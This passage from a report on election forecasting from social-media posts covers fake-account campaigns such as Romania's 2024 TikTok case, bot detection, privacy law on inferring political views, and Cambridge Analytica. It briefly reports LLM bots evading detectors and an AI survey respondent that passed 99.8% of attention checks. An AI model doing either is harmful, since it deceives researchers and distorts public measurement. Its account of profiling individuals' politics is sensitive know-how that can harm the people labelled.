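A network of fake accounts can distort a forecast based on post counts without persuading anyone, because a post that a few dozen people see counts as much as one that a million see. The accounts posted over 2,800 times about a Republican primary for a House seat in Arizona, backing Blake Masters against Abraham Hamadeh. If there had been 10,000 genuine posts about that primary, evenly split between the two, adding 2,800 fake ones would have raised Masters's share to 61%. Hamadeh won the primary, and the candidate the network backed in Ohio's Republican Senate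 primary also lost.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had 6.2% in a Romanian presidential poll taken from 15 to 20 November 2024. On 24 November he won the first round with 22.9%. The Constitutional Court annulled the election in December, after the intelligence services described a large campaign for him on TikTok.

The campaign mixed several kinds of posting. According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), a network of 25,000 accounts became very active two weeks before the vote. Organisers on Telegram told supporters what to post, and an agency offered influencers €1,000 to share a video. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) also found thousands of organised "volunteers", but noted that the Romanian agencies had suggested foreign backing without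 giving concrete evidence.

On 6 December, TikTok (2024) said it had found only one network focused on promoting Georgescu, with 78 accounts. But later that month it reported another network, with 4,453 accounts, and by 7 January it had banned 22,764 more from the same network. This larger network mainly promoted the AUR party, and Georgescu to a smaller extent. Its accounts posted comments rather than videos and had about three followers each. TikTok did not know who had paid a company to post the comments.

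*Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) reports that prosecutors allege more than 20,000 accounts posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu. It is unclear how much the prosecutors' list of accounts overlaps with TikTok's. By May 2025 nobody had proved Russian involvement, and Šlerka found no strong argument that the TikTok campaign alone had won Georgescu the first round. The court had annulled the vote for breaches of the election rules, without measuring how many votes the campaign changed.

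In the same case, a public-relations agency hired about 130 influencers for a campaign commissioned by the liberal party PNL. The hashtag in their instructions changed along the way, and hundreds of comments promoting Georgescu appeared under their posts. The agency blames the platform that distributed the instructions, and the platform denies having worked for Georgescu. Even with a careful keyword filter, an analyst counting that hashtag could have credited Georgescu with posts that a rival party had paid for.

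Fake activity can point to the right result. An analyst watching TikTok in November 2024 might have noticed Georgescu's rise before the polls fully reflected it. For the repeat election in May 2025, however, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* found that suspicious accounts linked to George Simion, the AUR candidate, had four times the average engagement of those linked to Nicușor Dan. Simion easily won the first round, but Dan won the run-off with almost 54%.

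### Counting accounts instead of posts

Counting each account once protects an estimate against a few very active accounts. Suppose the 10,000 genuine posts come from 4,000 people, 2,000 on each side. If the analyst counted posts, nine false accounts could move A from 50% to 55% by posting about 123 times each. If the analyst counted accounts, those nine would move A only to 50.1%, and reaching 55% would take 444 false accounts, each posting at least once.

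That is an obstacle for someone running nine accounts by hand, but not for the larger operations. For comparison, the table includes an attack on discussion of Russia's disputed 2011 parliamentary election.

| Case | False accounts | Posts | Posts per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2010 | 9 | 929 | 103 |
| Russia, 2011 | 25,860 | 440,793 | 17 |
| United States, 2024 | at least 686 | over 130,000 | about 190 |
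| Romania, 2024 (alleged) | over 20,000 | over 2.1 million | about 105 |

If 100,000 real people had commented on the Romanian candidates and 10% of them supported Georgescu, adding 20,000 fake accounts that supported him would have raised his share to 25%, even if each account were counted only once. Weighting by age or region would not correct this either, because whoever runs the accounts can invent those details.

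### How detection works

Some detection programs assess one account at a time, using features such as its age, its followers and how often it posts. The Insider describes an American network in which a quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute, too fast for a person to type.

Other programs compare accounts with each other, looking for groups that share the same links, repeat the same text or post at the same times much more often than unconnected people would. Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting and Tracking Political Abuse in Social Media*, explain why this is necessary for political astroturf, a centrally run campaign that imitates spontaneous support. Real people who believe the message pass it on, so the accounts spreading it can look normal. The researchers' program therefore examined how each hashtag, link or phrase travelled between users during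 the 2010 US midterms, and it classified over 96% of its test cases correctly.

*Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) applied the comparison method to the 2024 US presidential race. The team searched 17.8 million tweets for accounts with unusually similar links, then read their posts, according to USC Viterbi's *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2024). Fifteen accounts had the same sentence in their profiles. The researchers found 34 coordinated accounts, of which X had suspended eight by late October. They had set a strict threshold to avoid accusing real people, so they probably missed many others.

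### Removing the wrong accounts

False positives are a problem mainly because most accounts are genuine. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that an LLM-based detector had a precision of 73% and a recall of 62% on TwiBot-20, a standard set of labelled Twitter accounts. If half the accounts in such a test are bots, these figures imply that the detector wrongly flags about 23% of genuine accounts. At that rate, among 10,000 accounts of which 500 are fake, it would flag about 310 fake accounts and 2,170 genuine ones, so seven in eight flagged accounts would be genuine.

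Wrongly removing genuine accounts wastes data, and it can bias the estimate if the detector removes more of one side's supporters than the other's. Suppose A and B each have 4,750 genuine supporters, and 500 fake accounts also support A, so that A's raw share is 52.5%. A detector that finds 80% of the fakes and wrongly removes 5% of the genuine accounts brings A down to 50.5%, close to the true 50%. But if A's supporters often copy slogans, and the detector therefore removes 15% of them and still only 5% of B's, A falls to 47.8%. The estimate is then 2.2 points too low, when it was 2.5 points too high before the correction.

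In Romania, TikTok found 1,183 accounts that put the same Georgescu hashtag on every video. Only 76 of them existed solely to promote him, and the rest belonged to real people posting voluntarily. If all 1,183 had been deleted as bots, 94% of the deletions would have been mistakes. It would be better to keep the real people but count each of them once.

Checking accounts by hand is not much more reliable. La Gatta and colleagues used data from a five-day experiment on a private social network, where 80 bots adjusted their behaviour to avoid detection. The human participants' F1 score for spotting the bots was about 0.45 overall, with 0.52 for native English speakers and 0.15 for everyone else, perhaps because the bots discussed American policy. People and programs made different mistakes, so combining their judgements worked better than using either alone.

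When detection is this uncertain, the analyst can report a range. If *m* is A's measured share and at most a fraction *f* of the accounts are fake, A's share of the genuine accounts lies between

(*m* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*) and *m* ÷ (1 − *f*)

If 52% of accounts support A and up to 5% of accounts are fake, A's share among real accounts is between 49.5% and 54.7%, so A may not be ahead. Choosing *f*, the assumed maximum share of fake accounts, is difficult.

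### The dispute over bot counts

Estimates of *f* vary widely. Twitter used to say that fewer than 5% of its accounts were false, while academic estimates went as high as 15%. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) cites an estimate of nearly 20% for some election discussions. Critics say the detectors behind such figures mistake many people for bots. The German researchers Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil have questioned whether the "social bots" in this research exist in significant numbers.

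The estimates also measure different things. A platform's bots may rarely mention politics, and bots that make up a fifth of accounts may write far more or far less than a fifth of posts. Headline totals can also mislead. In 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese network trying to turn Americans against AI data centres. OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026) puts the network at about 200,000 suspected accounts, but only 200 of them had posted on the subject. Linvill, who called the case a "non-story", traced at least 59 accounts and found that nobody had engaged with their posts, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

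A forecaster needs to know how many fake accounts are in the collected data and which candidate they favour. They can infer little about either from the total number of fake accounts on the platform.

### Posts written by language models

Repeated text used to be one of the best clues that accounts were coordinating, but an LLM can word every message differently, or translate it, at almost no cost. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates political discussion on Telegram to test detectors, cites an earlier simulation in which detectors trained on older bots became less accurate against LLM-driven bots.

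Detectors had similar trouble before LLMs. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) notes that the classifiers of the 2010s performed much worse on spam accounts designed to look human. LLMs can also improve detection. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) reports that adding them to detectors raised F1 scores by up to 9 points on TwiBot-22, a newer set of labelled accounts, though a higher score on existing accounts does not guarantee that a detector will recognise future ones.

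Linvill and Warren could tell that an LLM wrote the 2024 replies because some replies accidentally included its instructions. More careful operators would not leave that clue, so the networks we know about may be the clumsier ones.

LLM-written personas could especially distort estimates that rely on stance. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that LLMs imitating real users in political debates tended to exaggerate those users' traits. If fake accounts do the same, a classifier will easily identify which side they support, but label many vaguer posts by real people as neutral. Polling whole accounts may not solve this. PoSSUM used an LLM to check whether each account belonged to a real person, but fake accounts that also post about topics like hockey might pass. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility on an election estimate.

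The more alarming predictions are also untested. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk of large groups of AI agents that cooperate and adapt to the people around them, but it does not report a real case. The evidence from the 2026 US midterms involves more familiar methods. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) covers one operation, and Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report on another. Neither article shows that the accounts changed votes.

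### When the platform changes instead

A sudden jump in one candidate's posts may come from a change in search method rather than from fake accounts, because platforms decide which posts a search returns. According to Lantern's summary of a 2012 paper by Thomas and colleagues on the Russian attack, Twitter search results ranked by relevance contained 53% fewer bot tweets than results in order of time. An analyst who switched from one to the other, or whose data supplier did so unannounced, would see estimated support change although nobody had posted anything different.

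Moderation can also distort the estimate. When a platform bans a network of accounts, the network's posts disappear, and the candidate it promoted suddenly seems to lose support. In November 2024 TikTok told the Romanian authorities that it had blocked some of Georgescu's posts in Romania but not abroad, so a count could depend on the country where the analyst ran the search. The intelligence service later found the material still available in Romania. It also complained that TikTok had heavily filtered the other candidates' posts while treating his as entertainment.

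The number of tweets counted also depends on when they are collected. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) found accounts that got around the daily limit by deleting posts, which let them publish over 26,000 tweets a day. Recording the stream live would capture all of these tweets, but an archive search a week later might find none.

A platform's user base changes more slowly, as when Twitter's active posters shifted from left to right between 2020 and 2024. To separate these causes, an analyst can track a few unrelated topics alongside the candidates, because a change in ranking or search should usually affect posts about football and the weather as well. A burst of posts for one candidate from accounts only days old is more likely to be deliberate.

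### The incentive to manufacture support

If people treat posts as a measure of support, campaigns gain by producing more of them, which makes the measure less accurate. This effect, often called Goodhart's law, also applies to engagement such as likes. Šlerka's colleagues bought a thousand TikTok likes for a cat video for less than three euros, and the likes arrived within ten minutes.

Vassar and colleagues saw the effect in a four-week game in which 108 student teams ran bots to influence a simulated election. Teams earned points for changing the opinions of 4,000 AI-controlled citizens, and also for likes and reposts. Most chose to post in bulk. Their bots wrote 7.1 million posts, about 60% of everything on the platform. Each team could run up to 40 bots, for a possible total of 4,320, which is more than the number of citizens, so counting accounts instead of posts would not have removed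 the distortion from a forecast.

The students were playing for points rather than spending a campaign's money, but real campaigns have followed similar incentives. In Massachusetts people repeated tweets to influence search results, and in Romania organisers tried to exploit TikTok's recommendations. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about, not what they believe. Mention counts measure what people talk about, so these operations could distort them.

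None of these operators is known to have tried to influence a forecast, so it remains a conjecture that campaigns will post in bulk to change one. A campaign would have reason to do so only if the forecast could impress donors, journalists or voters. A forecast that nobody reads is less likely to be targeted, but its data can still include false posts meant for other audiences.

The incentive also complicates the advice to publish keywords before the vote, because a campaign that knows the list can fill its posts with those words. The analyst can avoid this by depositing a dated copy of the list with a third party and releasing it after the election.

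### Online surveys have the same weakness

False responses can also distort polls. Many online polls pay volunteers a little for each questionnaire, which gives people a reason to answer carelessly, repeatedly or with a program. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated answers. He calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have been enough to change the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

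Those numbers are much smaller than 1,111 because polls are smaller and the race was close. In a poll of 1,000 people that has A on 49%, about 20 false responses for A would create a tie. One false answer therefore distorts a poll more than one false post distorts a large collection.

A pollster can control who takes part. When a poll invites households at randomly drawn addresses, an outsider cannot add a thousand respondents, and the pollster knows how many people were invited. Polls open to any volunteer lack much of this protection, and an analyst of public posts has none of it.

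## Inferring individuals' political views: privacy and data-protection law

Forecasters want only a total, but to count each user once they must give each user a political label, and to reweight the users they must also infer traits such as age or past vote. Cerina's PoSSUM polls required a table of such guesses about individual X users. The Hopkins and King method avoids individual labels, but it cannot count each author once or reweight the authors.

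A program that adds each label to a running total and then discards it leaves little to misuse. If the analyst stores the label beside a username, anyone who obtains the file can look that person up. If the analyst shares the file, other people can use it in ways the analyst never considered, and nobody can retrieve every copy. Linking the label to a real name is the most serious step, and it is often easy because many people post under their own names. An employer or a hostile government could then act on the label, even if it is wrong.

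### How accurately programs can infer one person's views

The best-known early result comes from a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel of over 58,000 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes and answered questionnaires. The researchers made a table of users and the pages they liked, compressed it to 100 columns that captured its main patterns, and fitted a regression to predict each trait. Given one random Democrat and one random Republican, the model identified the Democrat correctly 85% of the time. This is easier than labelling people one at a time. If the model's scores follow a bell curve in each party and the parties are equally large, 85% on pairs corresponds to labelling about 77% of people correctly.

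Researchers can also use the accounts a person follows. In 2015 Pablo Barberá placed Twitter users and politicians on the same left–right scale, using a model in which

log-odds of following = politician's popularity + user's interest in politics − *c* × (distance between them)²

where *c* is a positive constant. Someone who follows several conservative politicians and no liberal ones ends up on the right of the scale. The method works even for people who have never posted anything.

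For text, *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* gives the most detailed recent figures. The researchers tested GPT-4o on 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats from Debate.org and on about 2,000 Reddit users. The model labelled each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then gave each user the most common label among that user's highest-confidence texts. The table gives F1 scores, where random guessing would score about 50%.

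| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org (%) | Reddit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 64.7 | 62.4 |
| A user's texts on non-political topics | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| A user's texts on politics | 75.0 | 82.9 |

Avoiding politics gave Reddit users little protection against having their political views inferred. On Debate.org, users' arguments about religion revealed almost as much as their arguments about politics, while arguments about sport, music and films revealed less. The scores stayed high when the researchers filtered out political content more strictly.

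The Reddit test was probably easier than labelling ordinary voters. The researchers chose people whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum, so the sample contained committed partisans and no undecided voters. They also inferred these users' parties from the forums instead of asking them. But newer models may well do better than GPT-4o.

Inferring someone's political views no longer takes much skill or money. Kosinski's team needed thousands of people who had disclosed their politics to train its model, whereas an LLM needs only written instructions. Alizadeh and colleagues found that LLMs with web access could infer users' demographic traits from a username alone with moderate to high accuracy, though the models showed some gender and political bias. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that LLM agents can also profile people who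 post under pseudonyms by piecing together their past activity.

### What 90% accuracy means for the people labelled

Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of people on each side, which is better than any of the results above. An analyst applies it to 100,000 accounts, half supporting party A and half party B. It mislabels 5,000 people on each side. The errors cancel, so the estimated split is still exactly 50–50, but 10,000 people are assigned to the wrong party.

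Labels are less reliable for small parties. If 5,000 of the 100,000 people support party C, a classifier that is 90% accurate for both supporters and non-supporters correctly labels 4,500 of the supporters. It also wrongly labels 9,500 of the other 95,000 people as supporters, so 68% of the 14,000 people on the list do not support the party. If C is an extremist party, someone wrongly listed could lose their job.

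The correction for classifier error described earlier recovers the true total:

(0.14 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.8 = 5%

But it can't identify which 9,500 people are on the list by mistake. A method can therefore be accurate enough for a forecast but far too inaccurate for decisions about individuals. A more accurate classifier would mislabel fewer people, but it would also reveal the views of more people who had kept them private.

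### The argument over public posts

Many researchers regard public posts as fair to use. Their writers chose to publish them, anyone can read them without permission, and people who post about an election usually want to influence strangers. A forecast that reports only totals does no obvious harm to the people who posted. Asking for consent would also bias the estimate. If candidates A and B are level, but 60% of A's supporters agree to take part and 80% of B's do, A's measured share falls from 50% to 43%.

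Critics reply that people post for a particular audience and purpose. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a use of information is acceptable depends on the expectations under which people shared it. Someone who argues with neighbours about a bypass has not agreed to be listed as a party supporter. The program may also create information the person never published, such as a likely vote inferred from a hundred posts about gardening.

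Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for a 2018 paper, and the results give the critics some support. Most users had not known that researchers used public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask permission first. But their answers depended heavily on the details of the study. For example, they were more comfortable with a study of millions of tweets than with one of a few dozen.

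In a Pew survey published in 2019, 74% of American Facebook users had not known that the company kept a list of their traits and interests, and 51% were uncomfortable with it after seeing their own. Facebook had given about half of the users a political label, and 27% of those labeled said it was inaccurate. The survey did not ask about election forecasts, and many people might accept an aggregate forecast that uses their posts but object to a stored label of their own politics.

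The argument that people chose to post publicly does not cover those who never posted, and staying silent does not prevent inferences drawn from their contacts' data. In 2019, James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell estimated that the tweets of a person's contacts contained about 95% of the information available for predicting that person's own words. In 2017, David Garcia used data from a defunct social network to show that its users' details and contact lists could predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not yet joined. These studies did not test political views, but friends often share those too.

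### EU law on political opinions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a username. Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal political opinions unless one of ten exceptions applies. Labelling someone's political views counts as processing, even if the organisation deletes the label a second later. The organisation also needs one of the legal grounds that the GDPR requires for processing any personal data, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned.

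A forecaster could try to rely on three of the exceptions:

- The person has given explicit consent, which is impractical for thousands of strangers.
- The person has "manifestly made public" the data.
- The work is scientific research or statistics, has a basis in EU or national law, and includes safeguards for the people studied. Because national laws differ, the same study may be easier to justify in one member state than in another.

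The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 to cover inferences. In a 2022 case, Lithuanian authorities had published the names of officials' partners under a national rule. The court held that the names were special category data because readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from them. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies even if the revealed information is incorrect, and even if the company was not trying to discover it. The protection would therefore cover the 9,500 people wrongly listed as supporters of party C.

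The court has read the exception for public data narrowly. In the Meta case, it held that visiting a website does not make a person's interests public, and that clicking "like" does so only if the person has knowingly chosen settings that show the click to an unlimited audience. In 2024 it ruled on a complaint by Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. It held that even if this remark had made his orientation public, Meta could not use other data about it, collected elsewhere, to personalise adverts.

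These rulings suggest that a forecaster who follows the other GDPR rules may count a public post announcing a vote for the Greens. Inferring a Green vote from someone's posts about cycling is much harder to defend, because that person has made public an interest in cycling but not a political opinion. The court has not yet decided a case about election forecasts, so this remains an interpretation.

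The EU's Court of Justice has, however, ruled in a case about a company that guessed people's politics. From 2017, Austria's postal company used social and demographic data to estimate which parties people were likely to favour. One man was upset to learn that the company had linked him to a party, and he sued for €1,000. In 2023 the court held that a breach of the GDPR does not entitle someone to compensation unless they show that they suffered damage, but the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

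Similar rules apply to EU institutions. Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data watchdog finds* (2024) reports that the EU's data-protection supervisor reprimanded the European Commission for targeting adverts by political views. The supervisor imposed no further measures because the Commission had already stopped.

### The EU DisinfoLab case

The Autorité de protection des données (2022), Belgium's data-protection regulator, ruled on a political classification of Twitter accounts in *Décision quant au fond 13/2022*. In July 2018 *Le Monde* had reported a scandal involving Alexandre Benalla, an aide to President Emmanuel Macron. EU DisinfoLab, a small Belgian association that studies disinformation, wanted to know whether a few very active accounts were inflating discussion of the scandal on Twitter.

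Nicolas Vanderbiest, a volunteer and co-founder, collected data on 55,000 accounts and sorted more than 3,300 of them into four communities, which roughly corresponded to the conservative Republicans, the far-right National Rally, the left-wing France Insoumise, and a mix of media accounts and Macron's party. The work also described some accounts as close to Russian media.

Critics questioned the findings before the full study appeared and asked to see the data. On 5 and 7 August Vanderbiest and the association posted spreadsheets online through open links. The files contained usernames, some of them real names, and at least one also included users' profile descriptions, which sometimes mentioned religion or sexual orientation. The French regulator, the CNIL, received about 240 complaints and enquiries.

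The association argued that users had made the data public, that usernames were freely chosen pseudonyms, and that Twitter warned users in its terms that their posts could be used for research. The Belgian regulator replied that public data are still personal data, and that a new use needs its own legal justification. People who had declared a political allegiance could expect others to comment on it, but those who had not could hardly foresee being labelled "russophile".

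The regulator judged the study and the publication of the files separately:

| Question | Study of the accounts | Publication of the files |
|---|---|---|
| Research exemption from informing people | Refused, because the association had no record of its processing and no public privacy notice | Refused, because the files contained unnecessary personal details and had no access controls |
| Journalism exemption from informing people | Accepted, because notice could have jeopardised the study | Refused, because nobody had weighed the public interest against the effect on each person |
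| Main faults | No prior assessment of the risks, and poor security | No legal basis, and no protection of people's identities |

The decision therefore did not prohibit political classification itself, but it required the association to assess the risks in advance and keep the results secure, even when acting as a journalist. It did not decide whether users had "manifestly made public" their opinions. It found only that the association had not shown that any Article 9 exception covered the sensitive data in the published files.

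The regulator accepted that defending the study's integrity was a legitimate aim. But it thought the association could have replaced the usernames with codes, removed the profile descriptions and given access only to identified researchers or accredited journalists. It also doubted that critics needed the raw data, since a clearer account of the method might have answered some of their questions.

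The Belgian regulator fined the association €2,700 and Vanderbiest €1,200. It had first proposed only a warning and a reprimand, but the CNIL objected and asked for a fine. The amounts were low partly because the GDPR was only two months old when the violations occurred and the defendants were a small non-profit and an individual. They had also apologised and destroyed the data. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, ranks the association's fine 2,156th of 3,051.

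### Proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A leaked draft would have limited special category data to information that directly reveals a sensitive trait, which would have removed the category's extra protection from most inferred political views. The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal.

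The published version would still have narrowed the definition of personal data. The member states' governments rejected this change, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). Their position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and adds standards for replacing identities with codes.

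A proposed exception for AI probably would not help forecasters. In the June draft of the governments' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the exception covers sensitive data that remain in an AI system's training or test data by accident, after the developer has tried to keep them out. It does not apply when the purpose requires sensitive data or when people feed the data into a system in use, and both are true of a program that labels voters.

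The draft's research provisions matter more, because they confirm that companies can carry out scientific research and that researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose without separately testing whether the two purposes are compatible. Researchers would still need safeguards, and EU DisinfoLab lost the research exemption mainly because it lacked them.

None of these GDPR changes is law yet. In late October, the European Parliament still had to agree on its own position before negotiations could begin. *Ranking*, by the Vienna-based privacy group noyb, analysed over 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament.

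### The United Kingdom, the United States and India

The UK kept Article 9 after leaving the EU, but its regulator's guidance on inferences is somewhat looser. Under that guidance, an inference is special category data if the analyst can draw it with reasonable certainty or uses it to treat someone differently. An educated guess usually does not count. UK researchers can process political opinions without consent if the work is in the public interest, but generally not to make decisions about particular people. A 2025 act confirmed that commercial work can qualify as scientific research.

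The United States has no general federal privacy law. Around 20 states have their own, but these laws typically leave political opinions off their lists of sensitive data and exempt information that people have made public. Many states also let campaigns and others see which party a voter has registered with. But California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the state's law lets residents ask a company for the inferences it has made about them, even those drawn from public sources. The law covers only businesses above a certain size or with large data operations, so it would not apply to most academic forecasters.

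A platform's contract can be stricter than American law. Twitter's developer rules prohibited inferring or storing a user's political affiliation, but allowed aggregate analysis that stored no personal data. An analyst who saves a political label for each account should therefore check the platform's current terms, even where no statute forbids saving such labels.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives no extra protection to political opinions, and it does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. One of the act's examples is a person who blogs about her views on social media. It is less clear whether the act also excludes opinions that a program infers from public posts, because the person never published them. The act's main obligations are not due to take effect until May 2027.

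An analyst could therefore store the same table of inferred votes with few legal restrictions in much of the United States, but would need a specific exception in the EU. Posts about one country's election can easily come from people living in another, so a forecaster who works across borders should follow the strictest rules that apply.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Researchers rarely measure how privacy safeguards affect an election estimate, but the likely costs follow from the methods.

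Publishing only totals doesn't make the forecast less accurate, because the analyst can still use individual labels to calculate them. Totals for small groups need care, since a table showing that the only Green supporter in a village is a woman over 65 may identify her. Hiding every group with fewer than ten people would remove almost the whole table if the groups were as small as the 1,632 groups in the earlier example. It would be better to publish totals for larger groups and the model's estimates.

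Adding random noise to the totals also makes it harder to work out one person's label. In a common version called differential privacy, the analyst might add noise with a typical size of 1.4 people to a count. That changes a candidate's share by about 0.03 of a percentage point among 5,000 users, but it makes the figure useless for a group of three.

Avoiding individual labels altogether reduces accuracy more. The analyst can label posts without keeping their authors' names, or use the Hopkins and King method, but prolific posters are then counted many times. The analyst also can't reweight by age or past vote, or find groups of coordinated accounts. One compromise is to keep temporary labels in memory, add them to weighted totals and never write them to a file. This is still processing under EU law, but much less data could leak.

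An analyst who has to keep a file can replace usernames with random codes and still follow the same users through a campaign. The key that links codes to usernames should be stored separately. If the file includes the text of posts, the codes give users little protection, because anyone can search for a sentence and find its author. The analyst should therefore remove the text before sharing the file. This limits replication, because other researchers can then check the arithmetic but not the labels.

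Deleting the data after the election limits the harm from a later leak, but also prevents anyone from checking them for mistakes. The Belgian regulator's suggestion of controlled access is a reasonable compromise. A project would keep the data for a fixed period, let named researchers examine them under a confidentiality agreement, and then delete them. Daily totals, code and instructions can stay public. Papers can use invented posts as examples, as *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* does.

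Independent ethics review does not change the estimate, but it takes time that a team may not have during a campaign. A team can get its method approved months ahead, but may need further review if it adds a platform or a new trait. In the United States, federal rules exempt much research on public information from full review, so a university may approve a study without asking whether users would object to being labelled. Reviewers should know which traits the program will infer, who can open the file of results and when the team will delete it.

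## How campaigns and governments use the estimates

Campaigns often want to know how people reacted to last night's debate, which argument to put in the next advert, or whom to contact. Posts can help answer some of these questions even when they give a poor estimate of the overall vote, which campaigns seldom need to know to within a point or two. The same data can also help someone discourage people from voting, or help a government find its critics.

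### What campaigns do with posts

Republican strategists adopted AI tools quickly before the 2026 US midterms, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). One tool, EyesOver, scans social media for sudden changes in public mood. A strategist called it "crazy accurate at predicting trends", but there appears to be no published test of it. Campaigns can then test a response on simulated voters sold by Aaru, or use MiroFish to predict how simulated people would react to news such as the end of a war. Neither step asks voters directly, so a campaign may not notice if the posts misrepresent what voters care about or the simulation misjudges their response.

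Democrats were more cautious than Republicans about using AI. The Democratic National Committee barred staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Gemini. In a March 2026 survey of political consultants, 49% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans said they used AI every day.

Tracking reactions is the least demanding use. Suppose posts about a candidate's housing plan jump from 500 a day to 3,000, and many of the new ones ask whether it covers tenants. The campaign can clarify the plan that evening, even if the people posting don't represent voters. Dropping the plan because 70% of the posts are hostile would be much riskier. The campaign would need a poll first, since most of the people who wrote the hostile posts may never have been likely supporters.

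Some products blur this distinction. LexisNexis' *2026 U.S. Political Media Monitoring Tool* lists trending topics in the media "along with voter sentiment". A campaign should find out whose words a chart like that is based on before acting on it.

Contacting individuals is more demanding because each person's label has to be right. Suppose candidate A's campaign sends reminders to vote to 1,000 people whose accounts look pro-A, and the reminders raise turnout by 2 percentage points. If 77% of the labels are correct, about the accuracy implied by the 2013 study of Facebook likes, A gains 15.4 votes and the opponent gains 4.6. A's net gain is 10.8 votes, compared with 20 if every label were correct. In many American states, a campaign can do better by looking up party registration in the voter file.

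Microtargeting goes a step further by sending different messages to different people according to their inferred traits.

### Cambridge Analytica

The most notorious attempt to microtarget voters with social-media data began in 2014. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had a Facebook app, thisisyourdigitallife, in which people took a personality quiz and gave the app access to their data. Facebook then also let apps collect data about a user's friends, unless those friends had changed their privacy settings. About 300,000 people used the app, and Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million.

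In June 2014 Kogan's company signed a contract to supply data to SCL Elections, the British firm behind the Cambridge Analytica brand. Facebook had tightened its rules that spring and refused Kogan's request for extended access, but it left the app running during a grace period until May 2015.

The ICO (2020), Britain's data-protection regulator, later reconstructed how the two companies used the data:

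1. Kogan used the quiz answers and likes of the app's users to build a model of personality, then applied it to their friends.
2. The companies matched these people to American voter files by name, date of birth and location. The matches eventually covered about 30 million registered voters.
3. SCL added commercial data and used machine learning to predict further scores, such as each person's partisanship.
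4. It grouped people with similar scores so that campaigns could aim adverts at them.

The company advertised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO thought this may have been an exaggeration, since the largest files the ICO listed held about 3,000 data points on 100 million people and about 500 on 160 million.

The methods were also less remarkable than the company's marketing suggested. The investigators went through 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and found mostly standard algorithms from free software libraries. They judged that the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had been used to train the models. Some of the company's staff had doubts too. Kogan, who by then had good reason to play down the work, said the scores were six times more likely to get all five of a person's personality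 traits wrong than all five right.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, when newspapers published the account of a former employee, Christopher Wylie. The company closed within two months. Facebook paid a £500,000 fine in Britain, the maximum under the law at the time, and agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica wasn't involved in Brexit campaign, ICO says* (2020). SCL Elections was fined £18,000 for failing to comply with an order from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and its director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running companies for seven years.

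Many people came to believe that Cambridge Analytica had swung both the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election. The ICO found that Kogan's data could not have been used in the referendum, because the data he shared with the company covered American voters. The company did a little work on membership data from UKIP, a party that campaigned for Brexit, but apparently took it no further.

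The American case is less clear. The ICO suspected that some of the data had informed advertising in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not determine whether any part of a campaign had used them. The profiling invaded people's privacy, but nobody ran an experiment to test whether it changed votes, by showing adverts based on the profiles to some voters and not to similar ones. Donald Trump's victory is poor evidence that the profiling worked, especially since the company had earlier worked for Ted Cruz, who lost the Republican nomination to Trump.

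### Tailored messages against one good message

Almost any reasonable argument changes some people's opinions a little, so an experiment testing whether tailoring helps has to compare a tailored message with the best single message for everyone.

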